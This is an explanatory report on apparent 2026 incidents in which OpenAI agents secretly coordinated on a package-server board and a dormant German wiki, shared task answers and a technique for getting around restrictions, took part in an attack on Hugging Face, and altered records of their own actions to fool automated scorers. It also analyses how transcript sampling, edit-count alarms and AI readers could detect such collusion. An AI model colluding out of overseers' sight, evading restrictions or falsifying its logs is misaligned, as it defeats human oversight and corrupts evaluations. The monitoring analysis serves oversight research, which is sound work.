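What the responders knew also failed to reach the leaders of OpenAI's incident response. According to OpenAI, those leaders still didn't know in early July about the board or how significant the agents' communication was. Their teams fixed the server's known weaknesses after the outage, and a new board appeared the day after testing resumed.

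### Which alarms might have worked

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this judgement in hindsight and gives no false-positive rate. The method may also work less well in future. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI found that the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

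OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, had risen sharply. A running test on the total number of unauthorised messages could have missed this rise, so a monitor would have to give serious messages more weight.

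A monitor could have detected the collusion by reading a random sample of transcripts, each the full record of one agent's reasoning and actions, though not immediately. One transcript from an agent that used the board is enough, because it leads the monitor to the board and from there to the other participants. If 30,000 agents were running, a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 98% chance of including at least one user of the board once 1,200 agents had used it. Three hours after the first message on the main board, when only 53 agents had posted, the chance of including one of them would have been 16%, and the monitor would have needed about 1,300 transcripts to raise it to 90%.

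Choosing transcripts by task would have been more efficient. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. A monitor with little time should have started with the agents assigned unsolved tasks, because those agents had no honest way to succeed.

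Waiting for an agent to report the others would not have worked. Among about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

### A message board on a dormant wiki

The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, uncovered the other incident. They found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public websites, mostly on a German-language programming wiki called DSEWiki, and published their reconstruction at collusion.wiki. The researchers had the posts and records of who visited the pages, but none of the agents' reasoning.

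The agents seem to have been answering timed research questions. They had many minutes for the first question, then a long break, but sometimes only about a minute for each later question. Many had the same questions as earlier agents, so an agent that could read the earlier answers had a large advantage.

The first agents uploaded lists of links to the wiki on May 24. On June 2, a human moderator cleaned up the posts as spam, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. Like OpenAI's responders later that month, the moderator mistook the evidence for something familiar. Mass coordination began on June 16, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. Visitors from internet addresses registered to OpenAI first appeared on June 21. The agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a last burst on July 1 and 2.

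The researchers inferred that the agents had a common origin from several kinds of evidence:

- The agents used over 3,700 self-given names, and many of these referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- Of about 17,000 edits on DSEWiki, 98.5% came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses.
- Within minutes of an edit, requests for the same page usually arrived from addresses that OpenAI lists for its web-browsing tool.
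- Running so many agents for six weeks would be expensive for anyone outside an AI company.

No single item was conclusive, since anyone can choose a name, Azure has many customers, and OpenAI's customers also use its browsing tool. Together, the items made OpenAI's models the likely source of the posts. They were weaker evidence that OpenAI itself was running the agents, because a large customer could have left similar traces. But the posts ended soon after the visits from OpenAI's addresses, which made it more likely that OpenAI was running them.

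Similar posts alone would not have shown coordination, because copies of one model may do the same thing independently. For example, Wijk and colleagues believe that two agents on the July message board separately invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart. The researchers could identify later mailboxes as copies only because the transcripts recorded one agent looking at another's mailbox first.

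The replies on the wiki are better evidence, because they show coordination even to a reader who knows nothing about what the agents were thinking. The agents addressed each other, asked for answers and pooled their results. One posted a technique for getting around its restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed that it had worked. When a moderator began deleting pages, an agent made a backup for the others.

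### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI acknowledged the incident on September 5, after Reuters had reported it. Its statement, quoted in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, referred to an incident "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". OpenAI classed this as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, and said it had disclosed similar cases before.

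This confirms that the agents were OpenAI's, but OpenAI did not confirm the number of posts or say when it learned of them. Reuters reported in *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (The Straits Times, 2026) that company officials had known for weeks. Nolan adds that the European Commission received an incident report from OpenAI but would not give the date.

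The number of names may not equal the number of agents, since an agent can use more than one name. Collusion.wiki does not establish whether the tasks were part of training or of a test. It infers from the timing that OpenAI employees found the posts and stopped the agents, but a run that ended on schedule could have left the same pattern, and the edits in July do not fit a complete shutdown.

If they are right about the visits, some OpenAI employees knew of large-scale coordination between agents six days before the June 27 alert and almost three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

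### An edit-count alarm

A simple alarm could have detected the activity on the wiki. In the last decade, DSEWiki had received 20 edits, or about one every six months. If edits arrived independently at that rate, the chance of three or more on the same day would be about 1 in 37 million, so an alarm set at three edits a day would give a false alarm about once in 100,000 years.

Real edits come in bursts, because one visitor may correct several pages. To allow for this, the monitor could raise an alarm only after 20 edits in a day, as many as in the whole decade. In the week from June 16, the agents averaged 20 edits every 16 minutes. The alarm might well have gone off in May, since up to 4,000 of their edits fell outside that week.

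But an alarm works only if somebody is watching that wiki, and the agents could have chosen any of a vast number of sites. By the same calculation, 100,000 equally quiet wikis with a threshold of three edits would together produce about one false alarm a year by chance. Spam would cause far more, and somebody would have to read the posts to tell it from the agents' posts. A monitor would also need the edit records of all those sites, which have many different owners.

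OpenAI was better placed than any outsider to detect collusion because it ran the environments from which the agents posted. It could have counted, in one place, the agents' attempts to write to any outside website.

Activity on other sites would have been harder to detect by counting edits. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds are only a handful of posts, which would not stand out on a site that people still use. Much of this evidence lacks independent confirmation, and for most of the newly found sites nobody has established which company's agents were responsible.

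### Incomplete and altered records

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the July attack, had far better records than the wiki researchers, but their understanding still depended on how much of the agents' activity they could see. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. Together these covered roughly 30% of the activity, and they remained unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90%.

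Messages on the board often contained the word PHASEONE, which Wijk and colleagues at first took for a phase of some large project. They learned only from the final set of transcripts that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. They had read this agent's messages without recognising it as an organiser, although it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

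A random 30% sample of the agents' activity would include both sides of only about 9% of their exchanges, compared with 81% for a 90% sample. OpenAI had picked the early transcripts for signs of intrusion, not at random, so the actual shares may have been different.

Wijk and colleagues checked the final set of agents by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. They traced 93 messages to the exact action and probably identified the agent behind six more. Because they couldn't trace the remaining message, up to about 5% of all messages could still have come from agents outside the set.

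This check covers only the main message board. The agents also communicated through other parts of the package server and through outside services. OpenAI collected most of the final transcripts by searching for references to the main board, so an agent that used only another channel could be missing from both the messages and the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe the other channels carried a small minority of the relevant communication, but they base this mainly on the agents they could see.

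At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, were also inaccurate because an agent had altered the record of its own actions. The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests by agents trying to fool an automated scorer. Subtle alterations would be harder to find, so 7% is a minimum. OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two groups may be referring to different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

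### AI as the reader

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so people could not have read them all in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. They found it often unreliable. It tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and it produced over a thousand pages of analysis that the investigators could only spot-check. An early search for deception missed the altered records, which a later, more specific search found.

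GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack and ran about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have caught it if it had. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, because it would be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's blind spots or to favour copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Errors in reading transcripts matter less for large counts than for rare behaviour. A search by GPT-5.6 Sol counted 700 attackers. If it missed 10% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 5% of the other agents, the true number would be about 750. The same error rates would make a search for something that only two or three agents did almost useless, because it would wrongly flag about 65 transcripts and might miss a real case.

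OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, and almost all the investigators' data came from July 7 or later. Most of the wiki posts were older than that, and according to collusion.wiki, neither OpenAI's final report nor METR's explicitly mentions the wiki. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected in an interview with Nolan that groups such as METR depend on a company's goodwill for access. OpenAI did provide more data when the investigators asked. Without it, they would have had to describe the attack from less than a third of the agents' activity.
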